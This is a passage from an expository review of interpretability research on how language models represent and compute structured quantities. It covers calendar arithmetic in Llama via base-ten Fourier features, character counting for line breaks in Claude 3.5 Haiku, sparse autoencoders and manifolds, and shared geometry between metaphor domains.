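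Gupta and colleagues set two requirements for calling the curve continuous. Steering shows that the curve meets one of them, because points between Tuesday and Wednesday give mixtures of the two days. Steering doesn't show that such activations occur in ordinary runs, and no ordinary weekday question has an answer halfway between the two days.

Another experiment used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, and offsets of up to 20 days. When the researchers separated the averages by offset size, the weekdays formed several circles, like the rings of a bent cylinder. The model was less certain about larger offsets. Steering around any of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the probability was spread more widely on the rings for larger offsets. A position on the cylinder thus reflects both the answer and the model's confidence in it. The method also worked on grids of words that a model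 learned from the prompt.

In all these experiments, the researchers changed an answer the model had largely finished computing. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer for this reason, and list manipulating intermediate steps as future work. Finding out how the model gets from August plus six months to February requires looking at earlier layers.

### Numbers as angles

A model can encode a number n as an angle of 360° × n/T on a circle, where T is the period. With a period of 10, each unit is 36°, so 3, 13 and 23 share one point. Each circle requires two directions in activation space, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, and this pair is called a Fourier feature.

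Several groups, including Kantamneni and Tegmark in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), have found Fourier features for numbers in language models. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) suit counting in tens. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the combined shape as a helix, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that the two also intervened by writing this helix into a model's activations.

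The advantage of angles is that adding numbers means adding angles. If α and β are the angles for two numbers, then the coordinates of their sum are

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

August is the eighth month, so "six months after August" requires adding 6 and 8. The table shows this sum on three circles, with a full turn of 360° subtracted from any larger angle.

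| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Angle of the sum | What the angle tells us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The sum is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | The sum is 4 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | The last digit is 4 |

These circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24. A circle of period 20 can, because each unit spans 18°, which puts the sum, 14, at 252° and both 4 and 24 at 72°. The number 34 also falls at 252°, but a circle of period 50 distinguishes it from 14.

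A circle of period 100 could in principle distinguish all the numbers below 100 on its own. But neighbouring numbers would be only 3.6° apart, so a small error would change the answer. On the circle of period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides. Circles with short periods therefore separate nearby numbers that circles with long periods locate only roughly.

A model could instead use the circle of months directly. Each month spans 30°, so August is at 240°. Adding six months adds 180°, which gives 420°. That is the same position as 60°, which is February. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that small networks trained only to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, compute with circular features. It was therefore reasonable to expect a language model to do the same with its circle of months.

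Both methods give February, but they keep different information in the intermediate steps. On the circle of months, 2 and 14 are the same point, so a model that only rotated around this circle would not record that it had passed December. A model that added in tens would represent the number 14.

### How Llama gets from August to February

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for that number in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of a starting month and an offset of one to 24 months, as well as on weekdays with offsets of up to 14 days and 24-hour clock times with offsets of up to 48 hours. For comparison, they included plain sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

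| Task | All questions | Answer within the same cycle | Answer past the end of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 65% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 71% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 71% | 100% | 61% |
| Sums | 97% | – | – |

With offsets of no more than one cycle, accuracy was 82% on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours. Most errors occurred when the answer went past the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December". This is evidence against the model finding the answer by rotating around a circle, because January has no special status on a circle and "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". The model was also poor at explicit modular arithmetic, such as "(8 + 6) mod 12".

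To find where the answer arises, the researchers trained an algorithm to search for a few directions in activation space that carry one part of the question. They tested these directions by patching. They copied the part of the activation that carried the starting month from a run on "six months after October" into a run on "two months after April". If the directions were right, the model should output December, two months after October.

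Each layer first copies information between tokens and then passes every token through a block of neurons. Just before the neurons of layer 18, patching the starting month at the last token gave the predicted answer in 93% of cases, and patching the offset did so in 98%. Just after those neurons, the figure for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. The model had by then combined the two parts of the question, and it became possible to patch the answer itself, which succeeded in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours.

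The circle of months was not at that location. Using the method of Engels and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues found that the starting month lay on a circle at its own token in many successive layers. But at the last token, where the model computes the answer, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

To find out what the model computes at layer 18, the researchers ran it on "6+8=", copied the directions that carried the result, and patched them into a question about months. The model then tended to answer February, whatever the question had been. On month questions, patching worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without it. The success rate was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks.

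They also patched in the other direction, from a question about months into a sum. Patching from "six months after August" made the model write 14 (6 + 8). If the model had gone round the circle of months, the patch should have carried over February, or perhaps the number 2. Across all the month questions, the patch produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never made the model write the name of a month. Patches from questions with the same month as the answer but different sums, 9 and 21, produced different numbers.

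The sums in calendar questions are always small, so the model may not represent the hundreds digit when answering them. This could explain the extra hundred, as in 114 instead of 14.

This experiment also explains many of the model's mistakes. When the model got a month question wrong, patching showed that it had computed the right sum in 63% of interventions. For "twenty months after October", it had reached 30 but failed to convert it to June.

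The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. Patching gave a regular pattern only if Monday counted as 5, while another intervention worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues suggest this may be because the week has no agreed first day. They are confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays as for sums, but say they don't understand how it numbers the days.

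### The neurons that do the adding

If the model adds in tens, the circles for plain sums should also appear in calendar questions. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find Fourier features in sums such as "8+5=" and recovered the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the sums lay on the same circles, even though the tasks' natural periods are 7, 12 and 24.

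They then used the probes, which had been trained only on sums, to steer the model's answers to calendar questions. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. They set the angle on each circle to the angle of 6 and expected the model to answer June instead of July. Averaged over all the questions, this worked for months, weekdays and hours.

However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size for this to work. Even then, steering largely failed on "three months after January" but worked for most targets on "seven months after January". The researchers conclude that these features may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Enlarging the circles tenfold also puts the model in a state it wouldn't normally reach. The patching experiments provide stronger evidence because they used values copied from ordinary runs.

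The search for the neurons responsible was more successful. In layer 18, the researchers found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output fell largely within the directions that carry the result of a sum. Using the same criterion, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28. Switching neurons off had the following effect on questions whose offset was no more than one cycle.

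| Task | All neurons on | Only the 28 on in layer 18 | The 28 off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons alone account for nearly all of layer 18's contribution, at least for weekdays and months. Other parts of the model also contribute, since accuracy stays well above chance without these neurons. When only the 28 were on, most of the accuracy lost on sums came from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

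The neurons fall into groups by period. Those in the period-10 group, for example, respond alike to sums that differ by ten, and they write to the circle of period 10. Different groups write in directions at right angles to one another, so they don't interfere. Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's circle, and the arrows combine to point to the sum. For "four hours after 18:00", they point to the angle for 22 on each circle.

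Two of the neurons deal with whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as one would expect without the circle of period 2, which separates neighbouring numbers.

The neurons' design also suits the formulas for adding angles, which require products such as cos α cos β. Each neuron in Llama computes two values from the activation and multiplies them. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends mainly on the starting time and the other mainly on the offset. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the starting time and offset, but they don't show that the neurons carry out the formulas exactly. For plain sums, both values depend on both numbers.

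Adding six moves the number's position on each of these circles by a fixed angle, whatever the starting number. In that sense, addition is a move within a spatial structure, and the model uses this structure, unlike the circle of months. To add 6 to 8, though, the model brings both numbers to the last token, where one layer writes their sum without passing through 9, 10 and 11.

The neurons also matter when the question is worded differently. The model got 81% of the standard month questions right, but only 51% of questions about a birthday some months away and 19% of questions about a pregnancy. Switching off the 28 neurons lowered the birthday score to 34% and the pregnancy score to 13%.

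### Layer 18 and layer 28

The two papers examined different stages of the same computation. At the last token, it runs roughly as follows.

| Layer | What happens at the last token |
|---|---|
| 15 | The offset, six, arrives from its own token |
| About 18 | The starting month, August, arrives |
| 18 | The neurons write the sum, 14 |
| 22 to 25 | A circle for the answer becomes readable |
| 28 | Wurgaft and colleagues steer along the curve |

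By layer 28, the model has finished the addition and converted the result into a month. Moving the activation along the curve there replaces one answer with the next. The remaining layers turn each position on the curve into a set of probabilities, so the model's output follows the curve. This is compatible with the finding that the model reached the position by adding 6 and 8 rather than by moving along the curve.

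A circular representation therefore doesn't imply that the model computes by moving around the circle, and changing the answer by intervening on the circle doesn't prove it either. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, Engels and colleagues had already written positions on the circle of weekdays directly into a model's activations. Such an intervention can show that the circle encodes the day. Evidence about the intermediate step would be needed to show that the model adds by rotating around the circle, and for calendar months that evidence points to a base-ten sum.

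Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not generalize beyond Llama-3.1-8B, and they only tested questions that required counting forwards. The model might handle questions like "four months before July" or "how many months from July to September" differently. A larger model might also handle the end of the cycle better.

They also did not explain the last stage, from 14 to February. The model could still use the circle of months there. At 30° per month, 14 and 2 fall on the same point, so a model that placed its sum on the circle by angle would get February without another step. But the model's accuracy on months falls from 100% to 55% when the sum exceeds twelve, so if it uses the circle this way, it does so unreliably.

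## Counting characters to break a line

Line-breaking is closer to perception than answering questions about months, because it depends on how text looks on a page. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. A person can see the margin, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to learn how many characters each token contains and keep count.

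*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains much of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to break a line. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the line breaks correctly at every width.

### One line with numbers

Their main example has a limit of 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". If each token is a word with the space before it, the count goes as follows.

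| Token | element | with | atomic | number | 13 | , | also | called |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Count so far | 7 | 12 | 19 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 35 | 42 |

The line has room for 8 more characters. "Aluminum" needs 9 with its space and would bring the line to 51, so the model should write a newline, the character that ends a line. In a matching example about element 50, the next word is "tin", which would bring the line to only 46, so the model should write the word.

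The prompt doesn't include the limit. The two lines above have 49 and 47 characters, and the next word would have brought them to 53 and 55, so the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model uses the length of an earlier line as a guide to the current one, but they did not establish how well it combines such clues from several lines.

### From token lengths to a count

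A token's initial vector encodes the token's length. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, then combine these lengths. Each head assigns the tokens so far weights that sum to 1, then adds up a vector from each token, scaled by its weight.

The researchers describe a simplified version with one head. Suppose the head puts a weight of 0.1 on each token since the last newline and the remaining weight on the newline, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes its length, the sum for the example is 0.1 × 42 = 4.2, a tenth of the character count. This would work for lines of up to ten tokens, at which point the token weights add up to 1, the most a head can assign.

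Haiku uses several attention heads to count the characters in a line. One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output then favours counts of 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the newline, its output favours a count of about 40, roughly the length of eight five-character tokens. Short tokens lower this estimate and long ones raise it. Other heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points in the line. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

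This is like path integration in that the result is a sum of small steps. But Haiku estimates the distance from the last newline again at each token, rather than updating one running total as a walker counting paces would. The second layer can refine this estimate using the first layer's estimates.

### Why a curve works better than a line

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variation, and in the first three the curve looked something like a helix. A linear probe still predicts the count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985, although the averages don't lie on a straight line.

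A curve keeps neighbouring counts further apart. Activations can't grow without limit, and the model rescales them before each layer uses them, so the question is how well 150 points can be separated within a fixed distance of the centre. Take that distance to be 1. A straight line can run from −1 to 1, and a circle can have a radius of 1. A third option is to go round two circles at once, one slow and one fast:

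v(n) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2, where θ = 2.4° × n

| Arrangement | Distance between neighbouring counts |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.013 |
| One circle | 0.042 |
| Slow and fast circles | 0.151 |

The fast circle separates neighbours and the slow one locates them roughly, as with numbers in sums.

The drawback is that some distant counts become partly alike. In this example, the dot product of a count with itself is 1. It falls to −0.10 for two counts 15 apart, but rises to 0.65 for two counts 30 apart, because the fast circle has completed a turn. Haiku's count vectors show a fainter version of this pattern, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They show that it appears whenever one squeezes many vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, into a few dimensions as faithfully as possible. Earlier work found similar rippled curves for colours, dates and years, so the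 shape doesn't depend on the quantity being a position on a page.

### How sparse features cover the curve

The researchers first noticed the count through sparse features, which they found with a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features respond to different stretches of the line. At "called" in the example, two are active, one for counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other for roughly 45 to 65. Most counts activate two or three features, whose relative strengths show where the count falls between their peaks. Features for later positions cover wider stretches. The sum of these ten features alone closely reproduces the curve, with slight kinks.

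How a sparse autoencoder breaks up a curve depends partly on the autoencoder. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, one small group of features serves as a set of coordinates for the whole curve. Formally, there is a fixed set S of at most k features, where k is the number of dimensions the curve occupies, such that

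‖x − Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the features i in S

for every point x on the curve. Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ(x) is how active it is, and ε is a small error. In shattering, each stretch of the curve has its own features, with almost no overlap. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and some are redundant.

On artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, compact capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four features at once, the number the researchers had built into the data. The shapes shattered when it could use fewer features and were diluted when it could use more.

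Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution. To represent calendar years, many of the autoencoders learned some features that tracked the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same work, gives temperature as an example. A feature labelled as cold weather covers one end of the curve, and one labelled as extreme heat covers the other. As with the curve of rhyming words, neither label suggests a continuous scale.

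Steering with a single feature can push an activation off the curve. Features that belong to the same curve needn't point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues had more success grouping features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This method recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for the uncertainty of a scientific measurement.

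Autoencoders of three different sizes divided Haiku's character count into similar features. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because the start of the line gives the features a fixed reference point. But they also found three features that covered roughly the same range, from about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at any line width, one mainly in wide lines, and one mainly near the end of a line.

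### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of a finished line on a second curve, at the newline that ends the line. To find how much space is left, it has to compare that width with the current character count. An attention head can make this comparison when it assigns its weights. The head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much weight the earlier token gets.

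If the character count and line width both lay on straight lines, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, as do a count of 20 and a width of 105, even though the first line of text has 8 characters left and the second has 85.

If counts and widths lie on a circle, the head can rotate the count before comparing the two. At 2.4° per character, a rotation of 19.2° moves a count of 42 to the angle for a width of 50, and a count of 92 to the angle for a width of 100. The dot product of the rotated count and the width is then highest when 8 characters remain, whatever the width.

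Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" that compare the current character count with the line width. Outside these heads, the vector for each count is most similar to the vector for the same width, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After multiplication by a boundary head's matrices, the vector for each count aligns almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore puts most of its attention weight on the newline when the line is nearly full.

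The rotation shifts every count by about the same amount, which is one requirement for a move within a structure. But it shifts a copy of the count inside the head for a comparison and doesn't move the token to a new position.

One boundary head is not enough to track how many characters remain on the line, because the output of one such head is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Haiku uses about three of these heads in a layer, each with a different offset, and their outputs change most over different ranges. Their combined output forms a curve that lies almost entirely in two dimensions, with the counts of remaining characters evenly spaced along it.

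### Whether the next word fits

The model's late layers represent the space left on the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot these two numbers on two axes, the aluminum example is at (8, 9) and the tin example is at (8, 4). A straight boundary where the two numbers are equal separates the words that fit from those that don't.

Gurnee and colleagues built a classifier from such a boundary and tested it on real text. Given a random place where a newline belongs and one where it doesn't, the classifier ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors came from the model's predictions of the next word. The researchers think the mechanism must include more than this, because it also has to handle words made of several tokens.

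Whether the model breaks the line depends on a word it hasn't yet written. The researchers traced how strongly features influenced one another in the aluminum example. A feature for saying "aluminum" was one of the two strongest inputs to a feature that makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. So the model prepares the word before writing the newline, as a typist would, though only one token ahead. The pair of prompts supports this, since changing the expected word from "aluminum" to "tin" changes whether a break is needed.

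### Changing the count and misleading the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's main dimensions from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then changed the model's count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model broke the line. Changing the number of characters remaining had the same effect. These tests are more informative about the computation than steering a weekday in a late layer, because the model still had to compare the count with the width and the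 next word. But the researchers show these precise changes for only one prompt.

The researchers also used the mechanism to predict which ordinary inputs would mislead the model. Some heads involved in counting normally put weight on the previous newline. In listings of code changes, they also put weight on the marker "@@", after which it can make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, the heads put weight on it and the model no longer predicted the newline.

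This could have been a reaction to any nonsense in the middle of a sentence, so the researchers tested 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly code symbols or separators. Strings that received more attention weight from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

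The effect also appeared when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. They compare this with visual illusions, in which context changes how long a line appears, but they don't claim that the cause is the same. The test provides evidence about the mechanism without intervening on the model's activations.

### Reproductions in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for a representation of the character count in open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

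| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | R² there | Variation in top three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The stronger models had smooth curves and features with hill-shaped responses, as Haiku does. Size alone did not explain which models could do the task, since Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more, particularly how much formatted text it contains.

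The curve's location and shape differed from those in Haiku. The probe never worked best in the first two layers, where Haiku already has a good estimate, and three dimensions captured nearly all the variation, compared with six in Haiku. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters. That is close to the range of counts the researchers tested, so it may reflect that range rather than a fixed period in the model.

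Probe scores were again only loosely related to how well the models predicted newlines. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicted only about half as many newlines correctly. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the activations.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B and also found a helix, which a probe could read best at layer 5. Removing the helix's three dimensions sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. This agrees with the result in Haiku.

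They then tried to improve the model by improving the helix. The original model's first predicted line break was off by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on newlines, which trained a small set of added weights, reduced this error to 4.6 characters. Training the model only to bring its representation of the count closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions, reduced the original error to 7.3 characters.

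The model needs the helix to break lines well, but a noisy helix doesn't seem to be the main reason for its mistakes. When Todd and colleagues copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so training towards the helix must have changed something else that mattered more. Copying activations from later layers instead recovered much of the improvement.

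Neither study tested whether the open models use boundary heads. The closest evidence comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026). They found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compares the current position with a target length, such as when the model must write a sentence of exactly twelve words. They report that its geometry follows the same pattern as in a frontier model on another task, and that it also operates when the model must infer the target from context. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

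Other ordered quantities don't always form such a curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The average activations for table columns and for bracket nesting depth varied mainly along one dimension. Those for Python indentation varied mainly along two or three. Those for the size of a number, measured by its digits, varied mainly along four or five, with no clear order along them.

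The result for brackets is weaker than it sounds. In one model, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were almost identical and only depth 0 differed clearly, so the single dimension may mostly distinguish text inside brackets from text outside all brackets. Bassi and Tomar also measured only how their interventions affected a probe's accuracy, not how they affected what the models wrote.

### The comparison with place cells

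Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's ten count features with place cells in an animal on a straight track. The cells' firing ranges overlap and together indicate the animal's position, as the features' ranges do for position in a line of text. The researchers also compare features for the space remaining in the line with boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall. They call these parallels suggestive but imperfect.

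One weakness of the comparison is that place cells are neurons, while the count features come from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that such a network tends to cover a smooth curve with local, overlapping features, so the hill-shaped responses may come as much from the method as from the model. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The curve is a safer basis for the comparison, but its shape isn't specific to representations of place.

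The researchers liken the widening of the later features to the way brains represent larger numbers less precisely, so the widening is not specific to place either.

The other difference is that an animal changes its position by moving its body, and it can stop or turn back. Haiku has no body, and its character count can only rise until a newline resets it. In the experiments, the model processed existing text, so its predictions did not determine what came next.

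When a model writes its own text, each newline it produces becomes part of its input, and the next count starts there. But an animal gets much more feedback from its actions. For example, a rat that misjudges the length of a track runs into the wall, whereas the only result of a model's miscount is a line that is too long.

A line of text also has only one route, so a model has no opportunity in line-breaking to find a new shortcut, the kind that a cognitive map in Tolman's sense would make possible.

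## Whether metaphors give two domains the same arrangement

Places, months, numbers and positions on a line are each a single domain. Conceptual metaphor theory is about pairs of domains, such as war and argument, so testing it requires comparing the two domains in a pair.

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied three of Lakoff and Johnson's metaphors: ARGUMENT IS WAR, IDEAS ARE FOOD and IMPORTANCE IS SIZE. For the first, they asked whether language models arrange war words such as "attack" and "surrender" in the same pattern as the matching argument words, "criticise" and "concede".

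### The same pattern in different directions

A model could link the two domains by making the step from "attack" to "surrender" parallel to the step from "criticise" to "concede", like the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". Cowley and colleagues looked for a looser match, which the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called a second-order isomorphism in 1970. This is a match between relations instead of individual items. For example, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

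Shepard and Chipman compared objects with their mental representations, while Cowley and colleagues compare two domains inside one model. Both comparisons are like comparing two copies of a street map, one of them turned sideways. Every street points in a different direction on the two copies, but the angles between streets are the same.

### From concepts to a correlation

The researchers computed a steering vector for each concept from 72 prompts, each with one continuation that featured the concept and one that avoided it. They took the usual difference between the average activations for the two sets of continuations, scaled it to length 1, and checked whether adding it made the model write about the concept.

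They then subtracted one concept's vector from another's to get a "move":

m(x → y) = v(y) − v(x)

The subtraction cancels whatever the two concepts share, such as both being about warfare. Within each domain, the researchers measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between every pair of moves. They ranked these distances and correlated the ranks across the two domains. The result, Spearman's ρ, is 1 if the ranks agree perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

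A made-up example with three concepts per domain shows how this works. Suppose that a model has four dimensions, uses two of them for war and the other two for arguments, and assigns these vectors (without the scaling):

attack (1, 1, 0, 0), retreat (5, 1, 0, 0), surrender (5, 4, 0, 0)

criticise (0, 0, 1, 1), back down (0, 0, 3, 1), concede (0, 0, 3, 2)

The move from "attack" to "retreat" is (4, 0, 0, 0), and its counterpart from "criticise" to "back down" is (0, 0, 2, 0). These two moves are at right angles, and so is every other pair of counterparts. But ranking the distances between moves within each domain gives the same order in both.

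| Pair of moves | Distance in war | Distance in argument |
|---|---|---|
| attack → retreat, attack → surrender | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| attack → surrender, retreat → surrender | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| attack → retreat, retreat → surrender | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The correlation is therefore 1, although the domains have no direction in common. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the correlation is still 0.5 if we wrongly pair "attack" with "back down" and "retreat" with "criticise". Of the six possible pairings, three give a correlation of 1 and three give 0.5, for an average of 0.75.

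Wrong pairings score so well because moves that share an endpoint are related in any domain. Cowley and colleagues therefore shuffle the labels up to 5,000 times and recompute the correlation each time. They count a match if fewer than 5% of these random pairings do as well as the intended one. A list of three concepts can never pass this test, so the method needs longer lists.

### Water and thermometers

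The researchers first tried the method on a relationship with a known answer. They took 18 words and phrases for water, from "ice" and "snow" to "boiling water" and "steam", and assigned each a typical temperature. The matching domain was thermometer readings in degrees. The water texts contained no numerical temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained none of the water words.

The water words formed three series from colder to warmer, which gave 49 moves and 1,176 pairs of moves. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model with 26 layers, the correlation with the Celsius moves was 0.62. The shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 95% of them scored below 0.41. Fahrenheit gave almost the same result. The correlation was higher than for the shuffled pairings at all nine layers tested, and in two larger open models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B.

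The match did not come from a shared "warmer" direction. If there were one, the move from "icy water" to "boiling water" should be parallel to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C, but the average cosine between such matching moves was only 0.07. Even within a domain, the moves from colder to warmer were only weakly aligned, with average cosines of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. Sparse autoencoder features would not have revealed the match, since "boiling water" and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features.

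On a reduced set of tests at layer 10, 153 of Gemma's 400 temperature vectors failed to make the model write about their concept at any strength. The match remained when the researchers dropped the weakest vectors. It was also present at layer 0, with a correlation of 0.56 for Celsius, so much of the pattern may come from the words and numerals themselves rather than from the model's later computation.

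There is no metaphor in this experiment, since boiling water really is at 100 °C. The method therefore detects matching patterns whatever their cause.

### War, food and size

For the metaphors, the researchers listed matching words, such as "weapon" and "evidence", "digest" and "comprehend", or "tiny" and "negligible". They used only literal texts for the source domain, so the texts for "attack" described armed assaults, not attacks on someone's argument. They tested four layers of each model at matching depths.

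The table gives the number of layers, out of four, at which the intended pairing beat the shuffled ones. The last column compares the distances between the concepts and leaves out the moves.

| Metaphor | Word pairs | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen | Without moves (Gemma, OLMo, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | 11 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0, 2 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | 12 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

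The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD is the weakest. In Gemma, the match at layer 10 disappeared when the researchers removed a single pair, "swallow" and "accept", whose vectors had failed to steer the model. In Qwen, it disappeared at both layers they rechecked when they removed the weakest pair. The result for ARGUMENT IS WAR was much more robust. The match remained in every model at the depths they rechecked, even after they removed the weakest 30% of pairs.

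The last column of the table matters for what "the same arrangement" means. For vectors of length 1,

‖v(y) − v(x)‖² = 2(1 − cos(v(x), v(y)))

so the distance between two concepts also gives the length of the move between them. Comparing concepts directly asks whether long moves in one domain match long moves in the other. Comparing moves ignores their lengths and asks only about the angles between them. In Gemma and OLMo, war and argument match in the angles but not detectably in the lengths. If two war words have similar vectors, the matching argument words needn't. Shepard and Chipman's square and rectangle were about similarity between items, so by their original example only IMPORTANCE IS SIZE clearly passes.

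Cowley and colleagues' explanation is that the distances between concepts mix many kinds of meaning, whereas subtraction isolates the changes the metaphor is about. This is plausible and fits the temperature results, where the match was stronger with moves than without. But it also means the evidence for two of the three metaphors depends on the choice of measure.

Matching moves in the two domains of a metaphor also point in more similar directions than those in the temperature experiment did. At layer 10 of Gemma, their average cosine was 0.23 for size and importance, 0.12 for war and argument, and 0.11 for food and ideas. These values are small, but 95% of shuffled pairings scored below 0.12, 0.08 and 0.07 respectively. The two domains of each metaphor therefore share a little direction as well as a pattern.

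The researchers also tested an analogy between professions. A doctor has a patient, a clinic and a prescription, while a lawyer has a client, a law firm and a contract. They compared five professions in pairs, and the ten correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.92 at layer 10 of Gemma. Only medicine with dentistry and law with teaching beat the shuffles. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions are too similar for the method to isolate their roles, and six roles per profession leave little statistical power. The result is still awkward for their broader proposal that models arrange related domains alike because this makes comparison easy, since professions with the same roles seem an obvious place for that to happen.

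### What else could produce the match

The researchers chose the word pairs by hand, and the test shows only that their pairing fits better than most random ones. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) describes structural alignment, the central step in analogy, as establishing a one-to-one correspondence that maximizes the similarity of relations. With 11 pairs there are almost 40 million possible pairings, so if a result just passes the 5% threshold, up to two million others could fit as well or better.

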